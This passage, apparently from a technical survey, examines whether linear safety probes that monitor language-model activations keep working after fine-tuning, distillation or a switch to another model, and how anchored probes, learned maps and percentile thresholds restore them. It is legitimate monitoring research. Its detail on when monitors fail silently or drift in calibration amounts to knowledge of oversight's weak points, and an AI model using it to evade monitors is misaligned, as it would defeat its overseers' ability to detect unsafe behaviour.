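| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
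| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

A rotation of 35° sounds large, but simple geometry predicts only a modest loss. Suppose the two classes form equal, round clouds in activation space, with their centres a distance D apart and a spread of σ in every direction. A probe aligned with the line between the centres sees a separation of D/σ. If the line rotates by an angle θ while the probe stays fixed, the gap between the average scores shrinks to D cos θ. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud has the same width from every side. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation:

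d′ after the rotation = d′ of an aligned probe × cos θ

The next table applies this to a successor on which a newly trained probe would reach an AUROC of 0.92.

| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUROC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.920 |
| 17° | 96% | 0.910 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.875 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.759 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.500 |

Cosine changes slowly near 0°, so a 35° rotation lowers AUROC by only 0.045, just under Duan's threshold for a large drop. A 60° rotation would cause a serious loss.

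On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the geometry predicts. One likely reason is that a logistic-regression probe doesn't point exactly along the line between the class averages. It gives little weight to directions in which the classes overlap heavily, so changes in those directions hardly affect its score.

Suppose the difference between the class averages is (2, 0.75, 0) in the base model and (2, 0, 0.75) in the successor, and the spread within each class is 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the other two. The line between the averages has rotated by 29°, which would leave 88% of the separation if the spread were equal in every direction. Here, though, a frozen probe that reads only the first coordinate has a separation of 2 in both models. The best possible linear probe on the successor would reach √(2² + (0.75/3)²),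 or about 2.02, so the frozen probe keeps 99% of the best possible separation.

Tsatsos treats the extra separation as an exploratory finding because it rests on four distilled models and the chat models show no consistent pattern. The size of the rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUROC. The rotation also wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. An operator therefore can't judge a monitor by the angle alone.

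### What the small changes in AUROC leave out

The classes were slightly easier to separate in the successor models than in the base models, so comparing a frozen probe's scores on the two understated how much performance was lost by reusing it. In all eight cases, a new probe trained on the successor did better than the frozen one, by 0.006 to 0.033 in AUROC. On Llama's distilled model, the frozen probe scored 0.011 lower than it had on the base model, but 0.033 lower than a new probe.

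The measurements are also imprecise. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval for the change after distillation runs from about −0.045 to +0.039, and Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger because the tests share most of their training data. Measured accuracy was similar, but a loss close to Duan's 0.05 remains possible. Results on an independent set of 1,974 prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, are somewhat reassuring. The frozen probes' AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled models and rose by 0.011 to 0.053 on the chat models.

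Moving from the base models to the distilled models changed the probes' verdicts more than their ranking of prompts. OR-Bench includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With a threshold of zero, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of these on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. AUROC on OR-Bench, which depends only on the ranking, changed by no more than 0.042. An operator who checked only AUROC would have kept the old threshold and blocked many more legitimate requests.

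### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Two chat models | Four base models |
| Update | Quantization, LoRA, QLoRA | Distillation, chat training |
| Property | Four properties | Unsafe requests in XSTest |
| Prompt format | Chat template | Raw text |
| Read point | Last token | Average of the last eight tokens |
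| Layer | Six fixed layers | The layer that worked best on the training prompts |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the properties each study monitored. Duan's refusal monitor, which also used XSTest, was the most stable of the four, and its median loss of 0.005 is within the range Tsatsos found. Duan's high failure rate comes largely from the privacy and harmfulness monitors, and Tsatsos tested nothing like a privacy monitor.

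XSTest probes aren't always stable, though. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, XSTest probes deteriorated after extra refusal training, while anchored probes, which compare each input with fixed reference examples, held up better. Duan's safety adapters had little effect on the refusal monitor, even though the training seems similar. The difference may come from the strength of the training or the choice of model.

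The read point may matter as well. In a chat template, the last token comes just before the model's reply, so its activation may reflect the upcoming response, which fine-tuning is meant to change. An average over eight tokens of raw text may depend more on the content of the request, which fine-tuning does not change. The raw format could also make the chat models behave more like their base models, because it lacks the markers they learned to associate with conversations. Neither study tested these explanations by applying both formats and read points to the same model.

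The choice of layer probably matters less. When Tsatsos applied a simpler difference-of-means probe at every layer of every model, the largest loss was 0.030.

The amount of training can't explain why Duan found more damage. Tsatsos's probes still worked after distillation on 800,000 samples, a much heavier intervention than training a rank-16 adapter. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, further training by reinforcement learning alone barely changed the base models' activations. The average cosine between activations before and after this training was at least 0.9998, and the frozen probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. For the distilled models, the average cosines ranged from 0.79 to 0.96.

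A probe may also transfer well because it relies on the wording of the prompt, which fine-tuning doesn't change. A probe that responds to alarming language could therefore remain stable without tracking any deeper judgement of harm. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, but on OR-Bench the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because personal information is also visible in the wording and Duan's privacy probes were the most fragile.

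### Reading a property and controlling behaviour

Even if a frozen probe still predicts a property accurately, its direction may not affect the model's output, because accuracy requires only that the probe's score correlate with the label. The output might depend instead on a representation of the same property computed elsewhere in the model.

Researchers test for control by changing activations while the model runs. In steering, they add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation and see whether behaviour changes. In ablation, they remove the direction. If u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the ablated activation is

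h′ = h − (h·u)u

If the behaviour continues after ablation, the model didn't need that direction, or later layers rebuilt the missing information.

A direction can pass the detection and steering tests but fail the ablation test, in which it is removed. In experiments on Llama-3, logistic regression and difference-of-means both gave directions that detected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. Adding either direction changed how sycophantic the model was, but only removing the difference-of-means direction reduced the behaviour. In Gemma-2, removing the logistic-regression direction for refusal reduced refusals, while removing the difference-of-means direction slightly increased them. A developer who uses a direction to steer a model therefore has to repeat the steering and ablation tests after an update, even if the direction still works as a monitor.

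A preserved direction doesn't guarantee preserved behaviour either. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, self-published by an independent project, reports that the refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every quantized model it tested. That similarity did not predict which models would behave less safely.

The transfer results are limited evidence about behaviour because the labels don't record what the updated model did. Tsatsos's labels indicate which requests a well-calibrated model should refuse, and Duan's refusal monitor uses the same distinction between safe and unsafe prompts. If fine-tuning made a model comply with every dangerous request, a probe could still identify those requests perfectly. The probe would be useful for blocking them, but its score would no longer predict whether the model would refuse.

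## Moving a probe to another model or another scale

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so a frozen probe can still detect much of the signal it used, even after distillation has rotated the relevant direction. Separately trained models share no weights, so if an operator replaces Llama with Mistral or moves to a much larger model, the old probe often can't run at all, and where it can, its scores are usually meaningless.

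### Why the weights can't be copied

Width, depth and basis can all differ between models. Qwen2.5-3B's activations have 2,048 numbers and Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096, so a probe's weight vector for one doesn't fit the other. Layer 16 is halfway through a model with 32 layers but a fifth of the way through one with 80. Even when width and depth match, two separately trained models spread information differently across their coordinates, because training starts from random weights and later layers adapt to whatever arrangement the earlier layers learn.

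Suppose a second model computes the same three numbers as the toy model but in a different order, so that the router prompt's activation is (12.0, 4.0, −2.5) instead of (4.0, −2.5, 12.0). The toy probe for raw activations has weights (0.75, −1.6, 0.125) and a bias of −5.6. It scores the original activation at 2.9 and the reordered one at −3.3, although the second model has lost no information.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, an October 2026 study by Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos, reports that ordinary probes copied directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models have the same width and depth.

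### What identical behaviour implies

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, worked out how far two models' activations can differ if the models behave identically. A model computes its logits by multiplying its last hidden state h by a readout matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Let h′ and U′ be the second model's hidden state and readout matrix. The theorem has four assumptions:

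- Both hidden states have the same number of coordinates, d.
- Both models give the same logits for every input, so U′h′(x) = Uh(x).
- The first model's hidden states span all d dimensions.
- Both readout matrices have rank d, so every direction in the hidden state affects some logit.

Then exactly one invertible matrix A satisfies h′(x) = Ah(x) for every input x. Any d linearly independent rows of U form an invertible square matrix V. Lee and Kondor show that the same rows of U′ must also be independent, so they form an invertible matrix V′. Since the logits match, V′h′(x) = Vh(x), so h′(x) = V′⁻¹Vh(x) and A = V′⁻¹V. If the readouts also include biases, the hidden states can also differ by a constant c, which gives the affine relation h′(x) = Ah(x) + c.

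This relation shows how to convert a probe. Suppose the first model's activation is x and the second's is x′ = Ax + c. Solving for x and substituting it into the old score gives

w·x + b = w·A⁻¹(x′ − c) + b = (A⁻ᵀw)·x′ + b − (A⁻ᵀw)·c

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The matching probe therefore has weights A⁻ᵀw and bias b − (A⁻ᵀw)·c, and it gives every input its old score.

For example, suppose w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The second model doubles the first coordinate and then adds 1, and it halves the second coordinate. The matching probe then has weights (0.5, −2) and a bias of −0.5.

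| Input | x | x′ | Original score | Frozen probe on x′ | Matching probe on x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (5, 0.5) | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Second | (3, 4) | (7, 2) | −1 | 5 | −1 |

The frozen probe reverses the order of the two inputs' scores, so changing the threshold cannot repair it. Linear probes can still be used on the second model, however, because every linear probe on the first has an exact counterpart there.

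Some other kinds of probe don't have this property. Lee and Kondor consider families of continuous scores with finitely many free coefficients that combine linearly. They prove that such a family survives every invertible affine change only if it consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-1 case. This rules out probes restricted to a few chosen coordinates, because a change of basis spreads those coordinates over all the others. In a test with 64 coordinates and 20 random affine changes, a converted quadratic probe reproduced its old scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. A probe confined to the same 50 terms in the new coordinates did far worse than predicting the average.

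The theorem doesn't cover most probe transfers in practice. Llama and Mistral, for example, give different outputs and don't share a vocabulary. The proof also applies only to the last hidden state, while many monitors read middle layers. Lee and Kondor expect the relation in middle layers may be only approximately affine, or of another kind.

An approximate version of the result also holds. If the two models' logit vectors differ by a root-mean-square distance of ε, some linear map predicts the second model's hidden states with an error of at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of its readout matrix. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, for example, the bound is 5. The bound is weakest in directions that barely affect the logits, and a monitor may well read such a direction if it tracks something the model doesn't express in its output.

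### Angles to shared anchors

An operator who wants to convert a probe has to estimate A and c from data. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), by Luca Moschella and colleagues, proposed a way to avoid this. The developer picks k example texts, called anchors, runs them through each model, and describes every new input by its similarity to each anchor:

r(x) = (s(x, a₁), s(x, a₂), …, s(x, aₖ))

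Here s is the cosine similarity or the angle itself. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that a cosine between activations from two different models would be meaningless, because there is no known correspondence between their coordinates. Each model therefore compares the input only with its own activations for the anchors. The result has k numbers whatever the model's width, and each position refers to the same anchor text in every model.

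Angles survive rotation and uniform rescaling. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and let α be a positive number. Then

cos(αQx, αQa) = α²xᵀQᵀQa / (α‖x‖ · α‖a‖) = xᵀa / (‖x‖‖a‖) = cos(x, a)

The proof also works if Q has more rows than columns, for example, when a wider model contains the same arrangement of points in a larger space.

Angles don't survive shifts or uneven stretching. The next table shows an input x and two anchors in two dimensions.

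| Change applied to all three | x | a₁ | a₂ | Angle to a₁ | Angle to a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 56.3° | 33.7° |
| Quarter turn, then doubling | (−6, 4) | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 56.3° | 33.7° |
| First coordinate tripled | (6, 3) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 26.6° | 63.4° |
| 2 subtracted from second coordinate | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | (0, −1) | 90.0° | 116.6° |

In the last two rows, even the nearest anchor has changed. This matters for language models because transformer activations tend to lie in a narrow cone well away from the origin and to vary far more in some directions than in others.

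### Removing shifts and stretching

Moschella and colleagues noted that other similarity functions could remove other differences between models. Whitening does this for affine ones. It subtracts the mean activation μ and rescales so that the data varies equally in every direction:

z = Σ⁻¹ᐟ²(x − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose again that x′ = Ax + c. The second model's mean is then μ′ = Aμ + c and its covariance is Σ′ = AΣAᵀ, which gives

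z′ = Σ′⁻¹ᐟ²A(x − μ) = Σ′⁻¹ᐟ²AΣ¹ᐟ²z = Qz

The matrix Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, because

QQᵀ = Σ′⁻¹ᐟ²AΣAᵀΣ′⁻¹ᐟ² = Σ′⁻¹ᐟ²Σ′Σ′⁻¹ᐟ² = I

Whitening each model separately turns any invertible affine difference between them into a rotation, which preserves both angles and lengths. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen et al., 2026) therefore compares whitened vectors by their inner product instead of their cosine, which discards length information.

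The proof requires the mean and covariance to come from the same texts in both models. Estimating an invertible covariance for 4,096 coordinates takes at least 4,097 texts, and a stable estimate takes many more. Svendsen and colleagues stabilise the estimate by blending it with a covariance that has equal spread in every direction, weighted at 15%, which makes the invariance only approximate.

Svendsen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 template-generated sentences with GPT-2, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Gemma-3-1B. They checked how often a sentence's closest relative representation in another model belonged to the same sentence. With cosines and random anchors, the sentences matched less than 2% of the time in 11 of the 12 model pairings. With whitening and learned anchors, each a weighted average of many texts, they matched 82% to 96% of the time.

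Whitening alone wasn't enough. In a separate test on images, whitening with random anchors often did worse than plain cosines. Svendsen and colleagues suggest this happened because some random anchors lie close to the mean, where their coordinates are small and mostly noise.

### Anchored probes on six models

Bakker and Louizos used plain angles and random anchors, the combination that failed in that sentence-matching test, but many of their probes transferred well. Recognising one sentence among many similar ones requires much closer agreement between models than separating two broad classes. Bakker and Louizos also used mostly larger models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters in the main tests.

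For each text, they join the residual-stream activations from every layer into one vector (131,072 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B). They then measure its angle to the corresponding vector for each of 300 anchors, or 600 in the safety tests, and train a logistic regression on the angles. Because they join all the layers, they don't have to match individual layers between models.

The main pool consisted of two Llama models, Mistral-7B and three Qwen models. The trivia probes read the model just before it answered a multiple-choice question and predicted which answer was correct. The safety probes predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate classifier, would label the model's reply unsafe. The mathematics probes, tested on a different pool of four models, predicted after 128 tokens whether a solution would be correct.

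For each target model, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that did best on the other models in the pool and applied it unchanged. The last column shows how much of the same-model anchored probe's AUROC above chance the transferred probe kept, calculated as (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (same-model AUROC − 0.5).

| Test | Standard probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, transferred | Share kept |
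|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| MATH-500 (correct solution) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

Replacing thousands of coordinates with a few hundred angles reduced performance only slightly on the same model. The headline result, that transfer keeps at least 85% of the AUROC above chance, refers to averages within each kind of task: 99.1% for predicting the model's own answer, 90.7% for predicting the correct answer, 88.1% for mathematics and 85.0% for safety. These averages also depend on choosing a good source probe, which requires labelled data from several models. An operator with only one source model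 should expect somewhat less. In mathematics, for example, the average over all source probes was 0.752, compared with 0.780 for the chosen ones.

On TruthfulQA, the average over all source probes fell from 0.891 to 0.725. Much of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, where a probe trained on the model itself worked well but every probe from another model was close to chance. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions. Across the trivia tests, probes transferred better to models that answered more accurately. One possible reason is that a model that has learned a misconception represents the false answer the way other models represent the true one.

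The probes had mixed success on models outside the pool. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the trivia probes averaged 0.944, but the mathematics probe scored 0.524, barely above chance. A mathematics probe trained directly on GPT-OSS reached about 0.785, so the information was present, but in a form that the probe trained on other models couldn't detect. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in the mathematics tests, though it also differs from the rest in many other ways.

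On BeaverTails, the scores for outside models ranged from 0.575 to 0.792, but these figures are very uncertain. Only 1.5% of GPT-OSS's replies were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200.

AUROC also understates the loss for a monitor that must keep false alarms low. At a 10% false-positive rate, the transferred TruthfulQA probes had a recall of only 34%, which assumes a threshold set on the new model's own negatives. The probes keep the source model's mean and deviation for each angle, so every score can shift if typical angles are larger in the new model. Neither AUROC nor recall at a fixed false-positive rate reflects such a shift, so the results don't show that a stored threshold would work on the new model.

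After extra refusal training, anchored probes that used angles across six layers together held up better than standard probes and did better than anchored probes on a single layer. Bakker and Louizos trained the probes on 315 XSTest prompts, which also served as anchors, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples, half of which paired a harmful request with a short refusal. However, each test set had only 135 prompts, about 60 of them unsafe.

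One reason for the advantage is geometric. If an update rotates all activations together and the operator reruns the anchors through the updated model, the angles between activations and anchors don't change. If the operator keeps the old anchor activations, the same rotation can change every angle.

### The longest vectors dominate the angle

An angle across all layers doesn't weigh the layers equally. Suppose that an input and an anchor both have activations of length nₗ at layer l, separated by an angle θₗ. The cosine between the two joined vectors is then

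cos θ = Σ nₗ² cos θₗ / Σ nₗ²

so each layer's weight is proportional to the square of its length. With two layers of lengths 1 and 10, the second has 99% of the weight. If the angle is 10° in the second layer and 90° in the first, the combined angle is 12.8°. If the first layer's angle drops from 90° to 0°, the combined angle falls only to 9.9°.

Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers without adjusting their lengths. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, activations often grow longer with depth. If they doubled in length every eight layers in a 32-layer model, the last eight layers would make up 75% of the joined vector's squared length. An "all-layer" probe would then depend mostly on the last layers, and it could miss a property that is clearest in the middle ones.

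Scaling each layer's activation to length 1 before joining them would make the combined cosine a plain average of the layers' cosines. That would give more influence to early layers that carry little information about the property, so a developer would have to test whether it helps. Scaling whole layers doesn't help when a few very large coordinates dominate the cosine within one layer.

### Learning a map between models

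Instead of using anchors, a developer can learn a connection between the two models from data. In model stitching, a developer trains a small adapter that passes activations from the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector, has a separate linear adapter for each language model, followed by a shared network trained on labelled activations from many models and datasets. A developer can also run the same texts through both models and fit a map directly from one model's activations to the other's.

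Lee and Kondor propose a narrower version of the direct map. They start with a bank of probes on the source model and discard the directions that don't affect any probe's output. These are the directions v for which Wv = 0, where the rows of W are the probes' weight vectors. The map then has to match only the remaining directions.

| Method | What the developer learns | Data needed for a new model |
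|---|---|---|
| New probe | The probe's weights | Labelled examples |
| Stitching | An adapter between the two models' layers | Texts and a training objective for the combined model |
| ACT-ViT | An adapter for the new model | Training data for the adapter, after the shared network has learned from labelled activations of other models |
| Direct map | A map between the two models' activations | Unlabelled texts that both models have processed |
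| Lee and Kondor's map | A map for the directions that the probe bank reads | Unlabelled texts that both models have processed |
| Anchored probe | Nothing | The unlabelled anchor texts |

Lee and Kondor used their map to move monitors from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without labels from Mistral. The control column shows the same procedure applied to a model with random weights.

| Monitor | AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Control |
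|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The jailbreaking monitor lost most of its usefulness when moved, while the sentiment monitor lost almost none, so an average over several monitors would be a poor guide to any particular one. For toxicity and sentiment, the moved monitors did at least as well as new probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model.

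The narrow map does worse than the full map on properties the bank doesn't cover. When Lee and Kondor left privacy violations out of the bank, the full map still moved a privacy probe to Mistral with an AUROC of 0.929, while the narrow map reached only 0.677. They see the narrow map's lower score as an advantage, because it exposes a gap in coverage that the full map would hide. They call a monitor a "silent failure" if it lies almost entirely outside the bank's directions but the full map still moves it to three target models with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Of the 21 properties they tested, 24% were silent failures.

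Most operators would consider such a monitor successful but unverified. The share of the probe's direction that lies within the bank's span is the useful warning because an operator can compute it without labels. Measuring the drop in AUROC requires labels, and an operator who has them could check the full map directly. An operator could therefore use the full map and treat a low share as a reason to collect some labels.

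### Do readings stay comparable as models grow?

Some researchers expect probes to transfer more easily as models improve. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, more capable networks converge on the same pattern of similarities between inputs, even when one network processes images and another text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity between models rise with model size even when no real similarity exists.

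Width is part of the problem. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score that compares the overall arrangement of inputs in two models, should be near 0 for unrelated models. Without correction, its value for unrelated activations grows with the ratio of width to the number of texts. For 1,000 texts and purely random activations, it is about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at 4,096. Depth also raises the reported score, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest result, and deeper models have more pairs.

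Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the texts in one model many times and measuring how much similarity appeared by chance. After the correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Inputs still had similar nearest neighbours across different networks, but the distances between inputs were not similar.

Much of this evidence compares images with text, so two language models could still agree more closely. It raises a doubt about anchored probes because their inputs are distances. However, a result from Bakker and Louizos suggests that their probes may not need precise distances. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors across models using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, yet the safety probes kept more than 90% of their AUROC, probably because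 most of the wrong matches paired anchors with similar content.

Bakker and Louizos also moved a probe for correct MMLU answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. It reached an AUROC of 0.948, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. Even a probe trained on the smaller model reached only 0.682 on it, so that model's activations held little signal for any probe to use. These results cover one model family and one task, but they suggest that a developer may be able to train a probe on a small model and use it on a much larger one in the same family.

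A model's size alone doesn't determine what a probe can read from it. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's loss on each next token beyond what the model's confidence already indicated. The paper measured the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for confidence and activation length. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation. Much of an error probe's apparent success may therefore come from information already visible in the model's output.

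In the Pythia suite, whose models share a training recipe, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had a correlation of about 0.10. That is below Carmichael's cut-off of 0.15, as are the results for random and shuffled probes. Six other configurations ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. The three low runs included models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so the shared configuration mattered more than a 3.5-fold difference in size. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which have the same width, both developed the signal early in training, but Pythia-1.4B lost it while its predictions kept improving.

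The evidence that configuration is the cause is still limited. Only the configuration with 24 layers and 16 heads lost the signal, in two model sizes and a repeat on deduplicated data, so the runs can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Training also matters, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but retain different amounts of the signal.

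The effect of model size also depends on the property being probed. In Carmichael's tests, the Llama model with 1 billion parameters kept the error signal, while those with 3 and 8 billion lost it. Bakker and Louizos found the reverse for predicting correct answers, with probes working well on the 3- and 8-billion models and poorly on the 1-billion one. If an operator moves several monitors to a larger model in the same family, some may therefore improve while others stop working.

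## Rank-based and other relative readings

A developer who wants an anchored probe has to train it on angles from the start. With an existing probe, an operator can instead compare each score with other scores from the same tools. If a change of tools affects all these scores equally, its effect cancels out.

| Reading | What the operator compares | Changes that cancel exactly | What the operator must re-record |
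|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | A prompt's score with the scores of a reference set | Any strictly increasing map of all scores | The reference set |
| Quantile mapping | The new distribution of scores with the old one | Any strictly increasing map of all scores | The reference set |
| Matched control | A prompt's score with that of a nearly identical prompt | Any offset that the two prompts share | A control for every prompt |
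| Within-vector ranks | The coordinates of one activation with each other | Any strictly increasing map that is the same for every coordinate | Nothing |

### The percentile of a score

The operator stores a set of benign prompts that played no part in training the probe. After each change, the operator runs them through the new configuration and scores them with the frozen probe. A live prompt with score s then has the reading

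p(s) = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the reference set. To keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor flags a prompt when p is at most 0.01. With 1,000 reference prompts, this happens when at most nine of them score as high as the live prompt, so the threshold is the tenth-highest reference score.

Suppose the router prompt scores 2.9, the tenth-highest reference score is 2.0, and three reference prompts score at least 2.9. The router prompt then has p = 4/1,001, or 0.4%. If new tools lower every score by 1.2, the tenth-highest reference score becomes 0.8 and the router prompt scores 1.7. The same three reference prompts still score at least as high as the router prompt, so p stays at 0.4% and the monitor still flags it.

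In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) compared a fixed threshold with one reset in this way. They set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates, which gave 18 test cases in two rounds of nine. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight cases in the first round and two in the second, and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these cases.

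Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts returned the average false-positive rate to 0.96 to 1.02 times its target in all nine first-round cases. Shire and Kim averaged over repeated random splits of the benign prompts, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it, so their results do not show the error that an operator with a single reference set would face.

Converting scores to percentiles can't restore a monitor's lost ability to rank examples. Duan's recall figures already assume a new threshold after each update, yet the privacy monitor lost a median of 0.138 in recall at a 5% false-positive rate. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) re-set a frozen probe's threshold on 100 benign prompts after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy across test conditions went from a range of 50.0% to 84.8% to a range of 59.5% to 85.0%, so some results were still not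 far above chance.

### How many benign prompts it takes

The true false-positive rate depends on which benign prompts happen to be in the reference set. If the target rate is p and the set has n independent prompts, the standard deviation of the true rate is about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) = 0.0031, or about 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, it falls to 0.1 points.

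| Target rate | Reference prompts | Threshold | Standard deviation | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.31 points | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.10 points | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Highest score | 0.10 points | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.03 points | 0.05% to 0.17% |

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) derives a planning rule from the formula. The operator needs roughly 4/(r²p) benign examples to keep the true rate within a fraction r of its target p with about 95% confidence. Keeping a 1% rate between 0.75% and 1.25% takes 6,400 examples, and the same relative precision at 0.1% takes 64,000.

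*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* re-set the threshold to target a 5% false-positive rate, but the rates on new benign prompts were 4% to 9%. With 100 prompts to set the threshold and 200 to test it, the expected standard deviation is about 2.7 points, so sampling error could explain most of that range.

An operator who has promised a maximum false-positive rate needs a stricter threshold. With 1,000 reference prompts, the operator has to use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth to be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 1%. That threshold flags only 0.5% of benign prompts on average, so the monitor also catches fewer attacks.

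Sampling error matters less for consistency over time. If the operator re-records the same prompts and their ranking by score hasn't changed, the new threshold splits them exactly as the old one did. The true rate may be 1.3% instead of 1%, but it will be 1.3% both before and after the change.

Ties can also make a target unreachable, because no threshold can separate inputs with the same score. Berlin describes a fraud detector that gave its highest score to 24 of 59,706 legitimate transactions. No threshold could give it a false-positive rate between 0 and 0.04%, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.01% rate that Berlin reports for the same transactions. For a linear probe, computing and storing the score in float32 avoids most ties, even if the activations are in bfloat16.

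### The reference set has to resemble the traffic

A percentile describes a prompt's place among the reference prompts, so it gives the wrong false-positive rate if live traffic has a different mix. Suppose the reference set contains only ordinary prompts, and a threshold flags 1% of them but 8% of harmless questions about computer security. If those questions make up a tenth of harmless live traffic, the monitor will flag 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7% of harmless prompts instead of 1%.

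Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found much larger errors in *Beyond AUROC*. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B flagged 19.8% of the user prompts. MTK, a jailbreak detector, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Sampling error from 200 prompts is only about 1.5 percentage points, so most of the increase must come from the difference between the two sets of prompts.

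MTK's result is notable because the detector is itself built on ranks. At each layer, it sorts 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts by how close their activations are to the input's. It then takes the k nearest benign prompts and averages their positions in the combined list:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious prompts closer to the input than the j-th nearest benign one. With k = 3 and m = (0, 1, 1), r is 2.67. With m = (2, 4, 5), r is 5.67, which places the input closer to the malicious examples. The reading stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the distances, but it depends on which examples are in the reference set. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some malicious prompts to improve detection of one family of attacks, detection of others could get worse.

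Both sides of the comparison also have to use the same read point. In MTK's released configuration for Mistral-7B, the live prompts' activations are read one layer away from the reference prompts' activations, so the distances partly measure the difference between layers.

An operator without trusted benign prompts could rank scores among live traffic, but this fixes the share of traffic flagged instead of the error rate. A monitor that flags the top 1% of traffic will flag 1% even on a day without attacks, and if attacks rise to 2% of traffic, it must miss at least half of them. Traffic percentiles can still make a system's behaviour steadier. *Seeing the Options* (2026) used a traffic percentile to decide when models should decline all the options offered, based on the models' own probabilities instead of a probe. The spread in how often different checkpoints declined fell by 61% to 65%.

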